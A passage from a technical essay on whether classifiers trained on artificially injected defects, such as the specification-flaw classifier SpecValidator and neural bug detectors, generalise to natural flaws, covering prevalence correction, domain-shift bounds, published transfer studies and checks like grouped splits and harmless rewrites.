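The pass rates fit this explanation. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, injection cut the pass rate from 81.8% to 39.2% on 156 short, single-module tasks, but only from 35.8% to 34.2% on 53 long, multi-module ones. The lower starting point on the long tasks left less room to fall, but it cannot be the whole reason, because the relative loss was also much smaller, at 4% compared with 52% on the short tasks. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. Long specifications repeat interfaces and constraints, so many injected defects become "partially compensatable by the surrounding context". They also asked language models to point out inconsistencies, and the share of the reported passages that covered the injected defect fell as specifications grew longer. One cause may be that injection often left less of a defect to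 find in the longer specifications.

Software testers call this the equivalent mutant problem. An equivalent mutant is an altered copy of a program that behaves the same as the original. For example, changing a loop's condition from "i < n" to "i ≠ n" doesn't affect when the loop stops if i counts up from 0 in steps of one and n is at least 0. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent. No algorithm can identify all of them, because whether two arbitrary programs behave the same is undecidable.

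Equivalent mutants do less damage in testing than injected edits that remove no information do in classifier training. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system that writes tests to catch mutants and shows engineers only the tests that catch one. No test can catch an equivalent mutant, so engineers never see one, and these mutants only waste computation. An injection pipeline for training data has no such filter, so its mislabelled items train the classifier to flag a missing phrase even when an example supplies the information.

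### Correcting a score for prevalence

A change in how common flaws are is the only one of the four differences with a simple correction. Suppose a classifier gives a description the score s, its estimate of the probability that the description is flawed. That estimate depends partly on how many flawed items the training data contained. Bayes' rule separates the two influences when it is written with odds, where the odds of an event with probability q are q / (1 − q):

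odds that x is flawed = [p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 0)] × odds that any item is flawed.

The ratio in square brackets is the evidence from the text. If it is the same in training and in use, the score can be corrected by dividing out the old odds and multiplying by the new ones:

corrected odds = [s / (1 − s)] × (new prior odds / training prior odds).

A classifier trained on data in which 75% of items are labeled flawed, as SpecValidator was, might be used on a benchmark in which 15% are flawed (a figure assumed for illustration). The prior odds of a flaw are 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 in the training data and 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.176 in the benchmark. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9, so the text contributed a factor of 9 / 3 = 3. The corrected odds are 3 × 0.176 ≈ 0.53, or a probability of 0.53 / 1.53 ≈ 0.35, so the item is more likely to be sound than flawed.

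| Score in training conditions | Evidence from the text | Corrected probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 0.944 | 17/3 ≈ 5.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 33 | 0.85 |

A score of 0.75 equals the share of flawed descriptions in the training data, so it isn't evidence for or against a flaw. A description is more likely flawed than sound only if its score is above about 0.944.

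Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker derive this correction for any number of classes in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. Their example is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, although the disease is rarer in the population. The correction is valid if only the proportions differ, so that the sick and healthy people in the study each resemble their counterparts elsewhere. The scores also have to be calibrated, meaning that 90% of the items with a score of 0.90 are flawed under training conditions. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first.

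Injected flaws rarely meet the main condition because they are not a sample of natural flaws, and a change in what either class looks like changes the evidence ratio itself. A single correction for "flawed" is also wrong when the mix of defects changes, even if each kind of defect looks the same in both settings. SpecValidator's flawed items are about one-third vague, one-third under-specified and one-third noisy, and a benchmark is unlikely to have that mix.

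*MASH-Bench* (2026), a study of classifiers that estimate the risk of mass shootings, shows what can happen when the condition fails. On one data source, the correction did not help even with the true class proportions, because the classifier's scores carried no information about the label. On another source, where the scores were informative, the correction raised precision from 0.25 to 0.37 and lowered recall from 0.34 to 0.25, as expected when the threshold for a positive prediction rises.

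The new prevalence is usually unknown too. To estimate it, Saerens and colleagues correct every score using a guessed prevalence, take the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing. They tested this on artificial data with a classifier trained on equal classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the method estimated 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. On a benchmark with natural flaws, the method would treat any change in the scores as a change in prevalence. If the classifier gave natural flaws low scores because it failed to recognise them, the estimated prevalence would be too low.

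### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a more general result, which does not assume that only prevalence changes. They call the training distribution the source domain S and the distribution of interest the target domain T. Here S is the injected data and T is a benchmark with correct labels. Let H be the set of classifiers that the training method could produce, and let h be any one of them. With probability at least 1 − δ,

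ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂ + 4 √[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ.

The left side, ε_T(h), is the share of benchmark items that h labels wrongly. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is h's error rate on injected data, which we can estimate with a held-out test set.

The term ½ d̂ measures how far apart the injected data and the benchmark are. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the injected texts and some fraction of the benchmark texts. The largest gap between these two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers, is half the divergence, and d̂ estimates that divergence from samples without flaw labels. In practice, researchers estimate divergences of this kind by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. The more easily it succeeds, the larger the divergence. If GPT-5-mini's rewrites are easy to tell from human text, the term is large.

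The square-root term allows for the limited size of the samples. Here m′ is the number of unlabelled texts from each domain, and d is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are. Even with d = 100 and 1,000 texts from each domain, this term is about 4.9 at δ = 0.05. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. A network with 1.5 billion parameters is likely to have a far larger d. The formula is therefore useful mainly as a list of what can go wrong.

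The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single classifier in H achieves, adding its error rates on the two domains. It accounts for conflicts in what the label means. Suppose the benchmark consists of the same originals used as source items, and 15% of them have natural flaws. The injected data labels those flawed originals clean, and a correct audit labels them flawed, so every classifier gets each of them wrong in one domain. Originals make up a quarter of the injected data. A classifier that correctly labels the naturally flawed originals as flawed is therefore marked wrong on 0.25 × 15% = 3.75% of the injected data, while one that labels them clean is wrong on 15% of the benchmark. Hence λ is at least 3.75%.

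The proof shows why λ is needed. Let h\* be the classifier that achieves λ. The benchmark error of h is at most the benchmark error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree on the benchmark. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on injected data by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on injected data is at most the sum of their error rates there. The benchmark error of h is therefore at most its error on injected data, plus half the divergence, plus λ, which is the sum of h\*'s error rates on the benchmark and on injected data.

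Measuring λ requires correct labels for the benchmark. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) observes that most methods for making two domains look alike ignore λ for this reason. This omission can be serious. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs a case in which the source error and the divergence are both small but the target error is large. The bound is only an upper limit on the target error, so a large value does not show that a classifier will fail.

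### Why unlabelled benchmark items cannot certify transfer

Unlabelled descriptions are plentiful, and running a classifier on them takes little compute, but the results don't determine its error rate. Suppose a classifier flags 180 of 1,000 descriptions. Its accuracy is 100% if exactly those 180 are flawed, but only 64% if the flawed ones are 180 others, because it has then made 360 mistakes. The texts, the scores and the injected training data are the same in both cases.

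Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that, without further assumptions, labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine a classifier's accuracy on the target only if they also determine the correct target labels, p(y | x). Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a related example in which two domains differ only in how the target is labelled, so no amount of unlabelled target data helps.

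Plausible assumptions can fill the gap, but the answer depends on which one is chosen. Suppose half of the training items are flawed, and a classifier flags every terse description. In training, 80% of flawed items and 20% of sound ones are terse, so 80% of its flags are correct. On a new benchmark, 32% of descriptions are terse. Two explanations fit:

- **Only the mix of texts changed.** A terse description is still flawed 80% of the time and a detailed one 20% of the time. Then 39% of the benchmark is flawed, and 80% of the flags are correct.
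- **Only the prevalence changed.** Flawed items are still terse 80% of the time and sound ones 20% of the time. Then 20% of the benchmark is flawed, because 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.32, and only 50% of the flags are correct.

Garg and colleagues call these covariate shift and label shift. They use a similar example to show that no method can estimate the error correctly under both without knowing which one applies. Injected and natural flaws probably differ in both ways, and also in what the label means.

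Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method for estimating a classifier's error rate on target data. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source items below it equals the classifier's error rate on the source data. The share of target items below the same threshold is then the predicted target error rate. Across a range of mostly image datasets, the method estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods. It depends on the classifier being less confident where it is more often wrong, which may not hold for missing requirements. A description such as MBPP problem 294 reads as complete, so a classifier could wrongly label it clean with high confidence.

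## What happened when detectors were tested on both injected and natural defects

Detectors trained on injected defects have usually done much worse on natural ones. Most of the evidence concerns bugs in program code, because researchers can find real bugs by searching a software project's change history for fixes. Studies of written specifications are fewer and smaller, and their results are more mixed.

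### One bug detector on three test sets

Several research groups have injected small bugs into working functions and trained neural networks to detect them. The detectors often scored above 90% on held-out injected bugs, but on real software projects fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) investigated the cause in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*.

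Their main example is variable misuse, where a programmer writes the name of one variable but means another. In one real case, from an image-processing library, a function checks the horizontal shift `x_px` in a place where it should check the vertical shift `y_px`. He and colleagues took CuBERT, a language model for Python code, and fine-tuned it on equal numbers of sound functions and functions with a randomly injected misuse. They then tested it on three sets:

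| Test set | Buggy functions | Sound functions | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Injected bugs, balanced | 336 injected | 336 | close to perfect |
| Real bugs, balanced | 336 real | the same 336 | precision 7 points lower, recall 56 points lower |
| Real bugs, realistic prevalence | the same 336 real | 61,539 | precision 3% |

Each step changes only one thing. Replacing the injected bugs with real ones leaves the sound functions unchanged, so the false-positive rate f stays the same and any change in precision comes from recall r. Adding sound functions leaves the bugs unchanged, so recall stays the same and only prevalence changes. If He and colleagues had made both changes at once, they would have seen precision fall to 3% without knowing whether the detector failed to recognise real bugs or raised more false alarms because there were more sound functions.

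Precision is r / (r + nf), where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate, and n is the number of sound functions for each buggy one. The ratio n is 1 in the balanced sets and about 183 in the realistic one. In later experiments by He and colleagues, a classifier trained only on injected bugs had a recall of 35.4% and a precision of 3.4% on the realistic set, which implies a false-positive rate of about 5.4%. On a balanced set, the same classifier would have a precision of 87%, or 94% if its recall were 56 points higher. The drop in recall therefore explains almost all of the 7-point drop in precision. On the realistic set, even a classifier that found all 336 bugs would have a precision of only 9% at this false-positive rate.

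The detector lost most of its recall because injected bugs differ from real ones, and nearly all of its precision because bugs are rare. Losses were similar for a different type of network and for one trained on bugs from BugLab, a system that learns which bugs to inject.

Flawed benchmark tasks are much more common than buggy functions, so precision should fall less. If 15% of a benchmark's descriptions were flawed, a recall of 35.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.4% would give a precision of 53%. The higher prevalence would not improve recall, so the classifier would still miss almost two-thirds of the flaws.

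### Adding real bugs to the training data

To fix this, He and colleagues trained in two phases. The first used about 147,000 sound functions and the same number with injected bugs. The second used 626 real bugs among 118,888 sound functions, the same proportion as in the projects they came from. The table compares this with other ways of training, all tested on the realistic set. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

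| Training data | Functions flagged | Real bugs found (of 336) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Injected bugs only | about 3,470 | 119 | 3.4% | 35.4% |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |
| Injected and real bugs mixed | about 1,430 | 81 | 5.7% | 24.1% |
| Injected, then injected at realistic prevalence | 59 | 21 | 35.6% | 6.3% |
| Injected, then real at realistic prevalence | 71 | 46 | 64.8% | 13.7% |

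There were too few real bugs to train on alone, and the classifier trained on them labeled every function bug-free. Mixing them with injected bugs helped little, because the injected bugs outnumbered them by more than 200 to 1. Adding a second training phase with injected bugs at a realistic frequency raised precision to 35.6%, which suggests that much of the gain came from matching how rare bugs are. Using real bugs in that phase nearly doubled precision again and more than doubled recall.

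The two-phase classifier had much lower recall than the one trained on injected bugs alone. It found 46 bugs instead of 119, and missed 86% of the bugs in the test set. That may be a good trade for a programmer who would otherwise have to read thousands of false alarms, but it is a worse one for someone who wants to remove flawed tasks from a benchmark, because most of them would stay in.

Part of this trade of recall for precision comes from the threshold, since a stricter classifier flags fewer functions and a larger share of its flags are correct. But the two-phase classifier also ranks functions better. Its average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was three to four times that of the injected-only and mixed versions. Its users could therefore recover some of the lost recall by accepting more false alarms.

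The loss of recall depended heavily on the type of bug. For wrong operators, such as `<` in place of `<=`, two-phase training raised precision from 9.7% to 52.3% and lowered recall only from 49.1% to 44.0%. For function calls with two arguments in the wrong order, precision rose from 1.3% to 73.7%, but recall fell from 39.8% to 5.7%, and average precision did not clearly improve. The second phase had 872 real examples of wrong operators and 469 of swapped arguments, which may partly explain the difference.

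He and colleagues then ran the two-phase detectors on the latest versions of more than a thousand open-source projects. For each type of bug, two of the researchers independently inspected 100 random warnings and settled disagreements by discussion. Of the 100 warnings about variable misuse, 50 were bugs, 10 were code quality issues (mostly unused variables) and 40 were false alarms. Counting the quality issues as correct gives a precision of 60%, close to the 64.8% on the test set.

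The other two types show that a test set of real bugs can also mislead. Of the 100 warnings about wrong operators, only 6 were bugs and 80 were quality issues, mainly comparisons that work but break Python's style conventions. The detector had learned to flag these because similar changes appeared among the "real bugs" extracted from project histories. For swapped arguments, only 20 of 100 warnings were correct. On the test set, 14 of the 19 functions flagged for swapped arguments were buggy (73.7%), but 19 functions are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers read only flagged functions, so they could not estimate recall from the inspection.

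### Why another study gained recall

Fine-tuning on real bugs does not always lower recall. Richter and Wehrheim (2022), in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, also trained first on injected bugs and then on real ones, but they had about 33,000 real bug fixes. They tested whether the detector pointed to the exact location of the bug, using 2,028 real bugs and a separate set of injected ones:

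| Training data | Injected bugs located | Real bugs located | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Injected bugs only | 84.5% | 30.9% | 33.4% |
| Real bugs only | 8.6% | 16.1% | 19.3% |
| Injected, then injected into repaired functions | 85.1% | 32.6% | 27.7% |
| Injected, then real | 76.0% | 44.2% | 29.5% |

Fine-tuning on real bugs raised the share of real bugs located from 30.9% to 44.2%. The third row helps explain why. For that version, Richter and Wehrheim took functions in which a programmer had fixed a real bug and injected an artificial bug into the repaired code. The artificial bugs were therefore in the kind of function where real bugs occur. This barely helped, so the detector had mainly been missing the form of real bugs, and much less the kind of code around them.

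Richter and Wehrheim attribute the difference between their result and He and colleagues' mainly to how common bugs were in the training data. They kept buggy and sound functions in equal numbers throughout, whereas He and colleagues made bugs rare in the second phase, which encourages a detector to call almost everything sound. Richter and Wehrheim also had far more real bugs and injected more artificial ones into each function.

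However, their detector would not be usable on a whole project. With a false-positive rate of 29.5% and one bug per 183 sound functions, its precision would be below 2% even with perfect recall. The two studies made opposite trade-offs between missed bugs and false alarms, and neither detector had both high recall and high precision on real bugs at realistic prevalence.

Of the first and last versions in the table, the one trained only on injected bugs scores higher on injected bugs but locates far fewer real ones, so choosing a detector by its score on injected bugs can be misleading. Richter and Wehrheim suggest that fine-tuning made the detector forget patterns that helped only with injected bugs.

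In the same study, fine-tuning on only about 1,000 real fixes improved results, although more fixes helped more. He and colleagues used only a few hundred per type of bug. Collecting that many natural specification flaws would take a lot of work but would be feasible, and a classifier such as SpecValidator could then go through the same second phase of training.

### Whether more realistic injected bugs help

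Another possible remedy is to inject better bugs. In *DeepMutants*, Richter and Wehrheim (2021) first compared two ways of injecting a wrong operator. The weak method picks any operator at random, so a comparison such as `<` might become a plus sign. The strong method, borrowed from mutation testing, picks replacements that are harder to notice, such as another comparison. They trained the same simple detector on each kind of bug and tested both versions on real bugs and their fixes, where guessing would be right half the time.

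| Trained on | Accuracy on weak injected bugs | Accuracy on strong injected bugs | Accuracy on real bugs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak injected bugs | 89.0% | 66.5% | 53.9% |
| Strong injected bugs | 70.2% | 73.4% | 59.7% |

The version with the best score in the table, 89.0%, was barely better than guessing on real bugs. Testing on strong injected bugs ranked the two versions correctly, but testing on weak ones reversed the order. Richter and Wehrheim conclude that harder injected bugs can predict real performance better. The evidence is thin because it compares only two versions, and their 5.8-point difference on real bugs, measured on 284 examples, could be due to chance. Even the better version fell from 73.4% on strong injected bugs to 59.7% on real ones, so the harder test still overestimated its real performance.

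They then had a language model choose the replacements. The model sees a line of code with one word hidden and estimates which words would fit there. Sampling a plausible but wrong word gives a bug that suits its context, such as a variable of the right type where a random choice might have picked one of the wrong type. For variable misuse in Java, the results on injected and real bugs moved in opposite directions:

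| Training data | Randomly injected bugs located | Real bugs located |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random replacements | 85.1% | 18.5% |
| Language-model replacements | 48.5% | 32.5% |
| Language-model, then random replacements | 85.1% | 24.5% |

Training on the language model's bugs made the detector much worse on randomly injected bugs but better on real ones. Further training on random replacements restored its score on the randomly injected bugs but lost about half of the gain on real ones. There were only 118 real bugs of this type, so the exact figures are uncertain.

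The pattern did not hold for every bug type. For wrong operators, further training on the rule-based bugs improved results on real bugs too. For calls to the wrong function, every detector scored between 50% and 53% on real examples, about the level of guessing, though they scored 71% to 85% on injected ones. The injected bugs in these tests were all rule-based, so the results do not show whether a test set of context-aware bugs would predict performance on real bugs well.

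A follow-up, *Learning Realistic Mutations* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2022), found that bugs sampled from a language model scored nearly 70% higher at reproducing real bugs than the mutations used in software testing. SpecValidator's training flaws also come from a language model, but the procedure did not steer that model towards flaws that benchmark authors tend to make.

Injected bugs can also waste training when they are easy enough for simpler tools to catch. *The Power of Types* (2025) points out that a type checker, a standard tool that detects when code uses the wrong kind of value, could catch some of the bugs in the usual training and test sets. Including them can distort measured performance and bias the detector toward the wrong kind of bug. The misspellings in SpecValidator's data are a similar case, since a spell checker could find many of them.

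### Learning one source of errors and missing another

In *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection*, Auville, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors trained on one collection of artificial errors recognise another. They worked with MPI, the standard way for the processes of a supercomputer program to exchange messages. They injected errors into about 2,000 real programs from GitHub, producing some 34,000 altered versions. A few of the alterations were deliberately harmless, so that a detector could not succeed just by noticing that a program had been altered.

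They trained small neural networks on these programs and tested them on held-out programs from the same collection and on MPI-BugBench, a set of about 2,000 short programs written or generated to check error-finding tools. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen program with the error a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would give an area of 0.5, and the area does not depend on how common the error is.

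| Type of error | Same collection | MPI-BugBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invalid parameter | 0.981 | 0.823 |
| Conflicting access to memory | 0.931 | 0.758 |
| Mismatched parameters | 0.962 | 0.616 |
| Any error | 0.929 | 0.574 |
| Missing call | 0.946 | 0.474 |
| Wrong order of calls | 0.965 | 0.433 |

Only the detector for invalid parameters kept most of its performance on MPI-BugBench. An invalid parameter, such as a negative process number, is often visible in a single call, whereas whether calls are in the wrong order depends on what other processes do. The result for missing calls means little because MPI-BugBench has only about four examples. In the reverse test, a detector trained on MPI-BugBench quickly reached 100% there but did no better than guessing on the GitHub programs.

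Auville and colleagues also injected their own errors into the MPI-BugBench programs and tested the detectors again, which helps to separate the causes. The detector for mismatched parameters did best when they had injected such an error into a correct program, and worst on the errors already in the benchmark. It could therefore recognise the kind of error it had learned even when the program was unfamiliar, but it failed to recognise the same type of error in a different form. Similarly, Richter and Wehrheim's detector gained little from realistic surroundings without realistic bugs.

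Both collections contain artificial errors, so these scores do not measure performance on natural ones. To test that, Auville and colleagues ran the detectors on unlabelled programs from GitHub, selected those on which one detector was very confident and the others were not, and read 60 of them. Of the 50 flagged as faulty, 29 contained an MPI error, and 19 of those had the type of error the detector predicted. This is some evidence of transfer to natural errors, although seven of the 29 programs were exact copies of an eighth. Without those copies, the count is 22 of 43. Precision over all flags is probably lower, because the selection favoured confident predictions.

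### Specification gaps that look real but are easier to detect

The closest comparison for specifications is *IdeaAmbig* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of descriptions of machine-learning methods. It contains 163 real gaps that people ran into when implementing published methods, and another 497 injected gaps, each made by altering one important detail in a complete description. A description counts as ready if a competent programmer could implement the method without guessing at any essential part.

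One natural defect is in the description of a network that scores how strongly the points in a graph should influence one another. The description gives a formula for the scores and then normalises them, but omits a step in between that changes negative scores. The description looks complete without that step, and GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest model in the study, labelled it ready.

Ma and colleagues took care to make the injected gaps realistic. Two machine-learning researchers rated 50 gaps of each kind without knowing which were real, and judged 93% of the real gaps and 91% of the injected ones realistic. Models still scored higher on the injected ones. GPT-5.6-Sol labeled descriptions as ready or flawed, with 100 of each in both groups. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, was 67.5 on the real group and 86.4 on the injected group.

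Twelve of the 13 models scored higher on the injected group than on the real one, by 2.5 to 22.7 points. The exception was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which scored 57.5 on the real group and 55.9 on the injected one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On average, the 13 models scored 14 points higher on the injected group. Ten models scored below 50 on the real group, worse than random labels would score on average. A model that gives every description the same label would score 33.3.

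GPT-5.6-Sol's errors show where the difference came from:

| Error | Real group | Injected group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flawed descriptions called ready | 31% | 5% |
| Ready descriptions called flawed | 34% | 22% |

The detector missed about six times as many real gaps as injected ones, and it also raised more false alarms in the real group. The gaps cannot fully explain these results, because false alarms occur on the ready descriptions, whose known gaps have been filled. The two groups also come from partly different sources, cover different topics and contain different kinds of gap, with more ambiguity among the real ones and more missing procedures among the injected ones. The comparison in *IdeaAmbig* therefore changes several things at once, whereas He and colleagues could replace injected bugs with real ones and keep everything else the same.

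It does show that a gap can look realistic and still be easier to detect. The raters saw each gap alongside its proposed clarification, because they also judged whether the clarification was sufficient. Judging whether a known gap is plausible is a different task from noticing it in a text that reads as complete. A high realism score, such as the 86% that reviewers gave to a sample of SpecValidator's training data, is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will find natural flaws as often as injected ones.

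Ma and colleagues gave the models instructions but did not train them on either group, so the results do not show how training on injected gaps affects a classifier. The injected gaps were easier for the models even without training. Training might increase this difference if the classifier learned to recognize traces of the injection method, or reduce it if the classifier learned which details a complete description needs.

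A model could also give the correct yes-or-no label without finding the flaw. When Ma and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol to name the gap and its category, it identified the right gap in 16% of the real cases and 20% of the injected ones. When it did not have to choose a category, it found 40.5% of the real gaps. In the yes-or-no task, it gave both the correct label and a fully supported reason in 1.5% of its answers on the real group and 17% on the injected group. SpecValidator gives only a label, so it may have correctly flagged some descriptions because of a feature of the text other than the flaw.

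### Generated examples that improved a requirements classifier

The most favourable result for artificial training data comes from software requirements, sentences that state what a system must do. In *Synthline*, El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025) trained a classifier to identify the defect in a flawed requirement and tested it on real requirements from health-record systems and student projects. Language models generated the artificial examples, about 5,300 from DeepSeek-V3 and 6,700 from GPT-4o after duplicates were removed.

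| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real requirements only | 31.0% (± 5.0) | 25.6% (± 4.3) |
| Examples from DeepSeek-V3 | 42.5% (± 8.3) | 33.4% (± 2.5) |
| Examples from GPT-4o | 37.2% (± 6.0) | 32.9% (± 8.0) |
| Real and DeepSeek-V3 | 45.6% (± 2.7) | 43.1% (± 4.2) |
| Real and GPT-4o | 57.5% (± 22.9) | 51.2% (± 16.6) |

Classifiers trained only on artificial examples did better than those trained only on real ones, and training on both worked best. Some of what a classifier learns from artificial defects therefore carries over to natural ones. Training on injected bugs was also necessary in He and colleagues' experiments, where the variable-misuse classifier learned nothing from real bugs alone.

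However, the baseline is very weak. The dataset has 131 real requirements in six categories, one of which has only four examples. About 92 requirements were available for training and the other 39 or so were used for testing, so one or two requirements can shift a score noticeably. The best result also varied widely between training runs. More artificial data did not always help. Combining the DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o examples without real ones gave a precision of 30.8%, no better than real data alone.

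The task differs from SpecValidator's in three relevant ways. First, the language models wrote each example from scratch, so the classifier had no sound original to compare it with. Second, every requirement in the data has a defect, so the classifier chose among six types and never had to decide whether a requirement was sound. Third, several types have typical wording. An "optional" requirement contains words such as "may" or "if necessary", and a "non-atomic" one usually joins two actions with "and". These cues look the same in artificial and natural text, which makes transfer easier than it would be for a missing requirement.

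### Why mutants work better for judging test suites

Software testing offers better evidence that artificial faults can stand in for real ones. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults and about 230,000 mutants in five Java programs. They asked whether the real faults were coupled to mutants. A real fault is coupled to a set of mutants if a test that detects all of those mutants also detects the real fault.

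One study compared pairs of test suites that differed only in the test that exposed a real fault. It found that 73% of the real faults were coupled to mutants. Another 10% would need new or stronger mutation operators, and 17% were not coupled to mutants at all. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, and not only because they ran more of the code.

Coupling is a good reason to judge a test suite by the mutants it catches. Suppose a function fails on an empty list because its author forgot that case. A mutant elsewhere in the function changes "n ≥ 0" to "n > 0", where n is the length of the list. The change matters only when n is 0, so any test that catches the mutant has to use an empty list and will probably expose the forgotten case as well. The mutant and the real fault need not resemble each other, because a test checks how the program behaves.

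In the example, the mutant is a wrong symbol and the real fault is a missing line. The same test catches both, but a classifier that reads text and learns to detect the wrong symbol learns nothing about the missing line. Mutants that aren't coupled to real faults also matter more in training. A test suite can be useful even if only some of the mutants it catches are coupled to real faults, but a classifier learns from every example, including the many that don't resemble mistakes a person would make.

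For the same reason, coupling would be more relevant to the work of Larbi and colleagues, who tested code-writing models on altered descriptions, than to SpecValidator, which has to recognise a flaw from the text itself. If models that handle injected flaws well also handled natural ones well, the altered descriptions would be a useful test even if the two kinds of flaw looked different in the text.

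## Checks that need only injected flaws

Before collecting any labelled natural flaws, researchers can run five checks on a classifier such as SpecValidator, using only source items and altered versions of them. The first is for leaks between the training and test data, because a leak would distort every later result.

### Split by source item

An original and all its altered versions should go into the same training, validation or test set. Akli and colleagues report a random 80/10/10 split with the same proportions of each label in every set, but they report no grouping by source item. Without grouping, the training set contains another version of nearly every test item.

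Consider an original in the test set that has three altered versions. Each version carries a different label, and the split treats each label separately, so each version independently has an 80% chance of landing in the training set. The chance that none of them does is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Therefore

P(at least one altered version is in training) = 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

The same figure holds for an altered test item, whose three relatives are the original and the other two altered versions. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, defines the leakage rate as the share of test items that have a relative in training. Its rate would be 75% under a random split and is zero when near-duplicates are kept on the same side of the split.

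This kind of leak could help a classifier most with missing requirements. For example, the training data might contain a request to sort a matrix "in ascending order", labelled clean, while the test data contains the same request without those words. A classifier that has memorised the first version can spot the gap without having learned what a complete sorting task needs. It could not do this on a new benchmark, where it has not seen the originals. But the leak could also lower the score, because versions of the same task carry different labels, and a classifier that only recognises the topic may give a test item the label of the version it saw in training. Retraining on a grouped split and comparing the scores would show whether the leak raises or lowers the score.

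The effect was moderate in one study of text classifiers that sort purchases into categories. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) compared leaking and leak-free splits for 24 combinations of data and trained word-based classifier. The leaking split overstated accuracy in all 24, by 0.8 to 8.6 points.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends removing duplicates and grouping each record with everything derived from it before splitting the data. Examples in a prompt need the same separation from the test data. When *From Lab to Reality* (2025) gives a language model either the vulnerable or the repaired version of a function as an example, it excludes both versions from the test.

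A large drop after grouping means the original score depended on memorising training items related to the test items. If the score barely changes, the classifier can handle new source items, but only from the same benchmarks, altered in the same ways by the same model.

### Harmless rewrites

Researchers can test whether SpecValidator is detecting GPT-5-mini's style instead of flaws by having GPT-5-mini rewrite held-out, unflawed items without changing their requirements. The matrix problem might become "Write a function that sorts a given matrix by the sum of its rows, in ascending order". If the classifier flags 10% of the originals and 35% of the rewrites, the rewriting alone has added 25 percentage points to its false-positive rate. Akli and colleagues do not report such a control.

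The harmless rewrites should change about as much text as the injected flaws do. Removing a constraint may delete only three words, so some of the harmless edits should also be small deletions of words that add nothing. Someone also has to read a sample of the rewrites, because a language model can lose a requirement while paraphrasing. SpecValidator will probably call some harmless rewrites vague, because many of its "vague" training items are themselves rewrites that keep the meaning. An increase in the "under-specified" label would be more worrying.

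If a classifier fails, researchers can add harmless rewrites to its training data as clean examples, so that the rewriter's style appears under both labels. *Neural Bug Finding* (Habib and Pradel, 2019) used a similar remedy for networks trained to detect 20 kinds of bug, including expressions that combine operators in a confusing way. When the bug-free examples were a random sample of code, a network could detect that kind of bug by flagging any expression with two operands. Habib and Pradel therefore paired each buggy function with the most similar bug-free one. Precision rose for most kinds of bug, but median recall fell from 93% to 81%, a drop they attribute mainly to the harder learning task.

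After this retraining, the classifier needs a test on a kind of harmless rewrite that the retraining did not use. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, made 11 kinds of harmless change to program code, such as renaming a function or adding a comment, and tested six detectors of security flaws. On one dataset, changing the test functions lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on average. Training on functions changed in the same way recovered 69% of that loss, but training on functions changed in a different way made the loss 30% larger. Training on a random mix of the other changes recovered part of the loss, which is a reason to retrain on many kinds of rewrite.

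A classifier that passes is probably not relying on the writer's style. It could still be relying on length.

### Shallow baselines

A classifier's score is hard to interpret without the score that a trivial rule would get on the same data. Three-quarters of SpecValidator's data has a flaw label. If the three flaw labels were merged into one, a rule that flagged everything would have a precision of 75%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.86 for that label.

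Even with four labels, a rule can score well without assessing the task. Suppose a rule used a spell checker to identify every noisy item, then guessed at random among the other three labels for the rest. Its F1 would be 1 for noise and one-third for each of the others, an average of 0.50, which is higher than the 0.469 that GPT-5-mini scored without examples. Researchers should therefore report results for each label separately and compare them with those of a small classifier given only features such as length, source benchmark, misspellings, unmatched brackets and the presence of a worked example.

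Such baselines have exposed weak datasets before. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) found that a simple linear classifier using short sequences of code tokens beat VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding security flaws, on VulDeePecker's own dataset. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, without the order of the words, and compared it with the best published model on three datasets:

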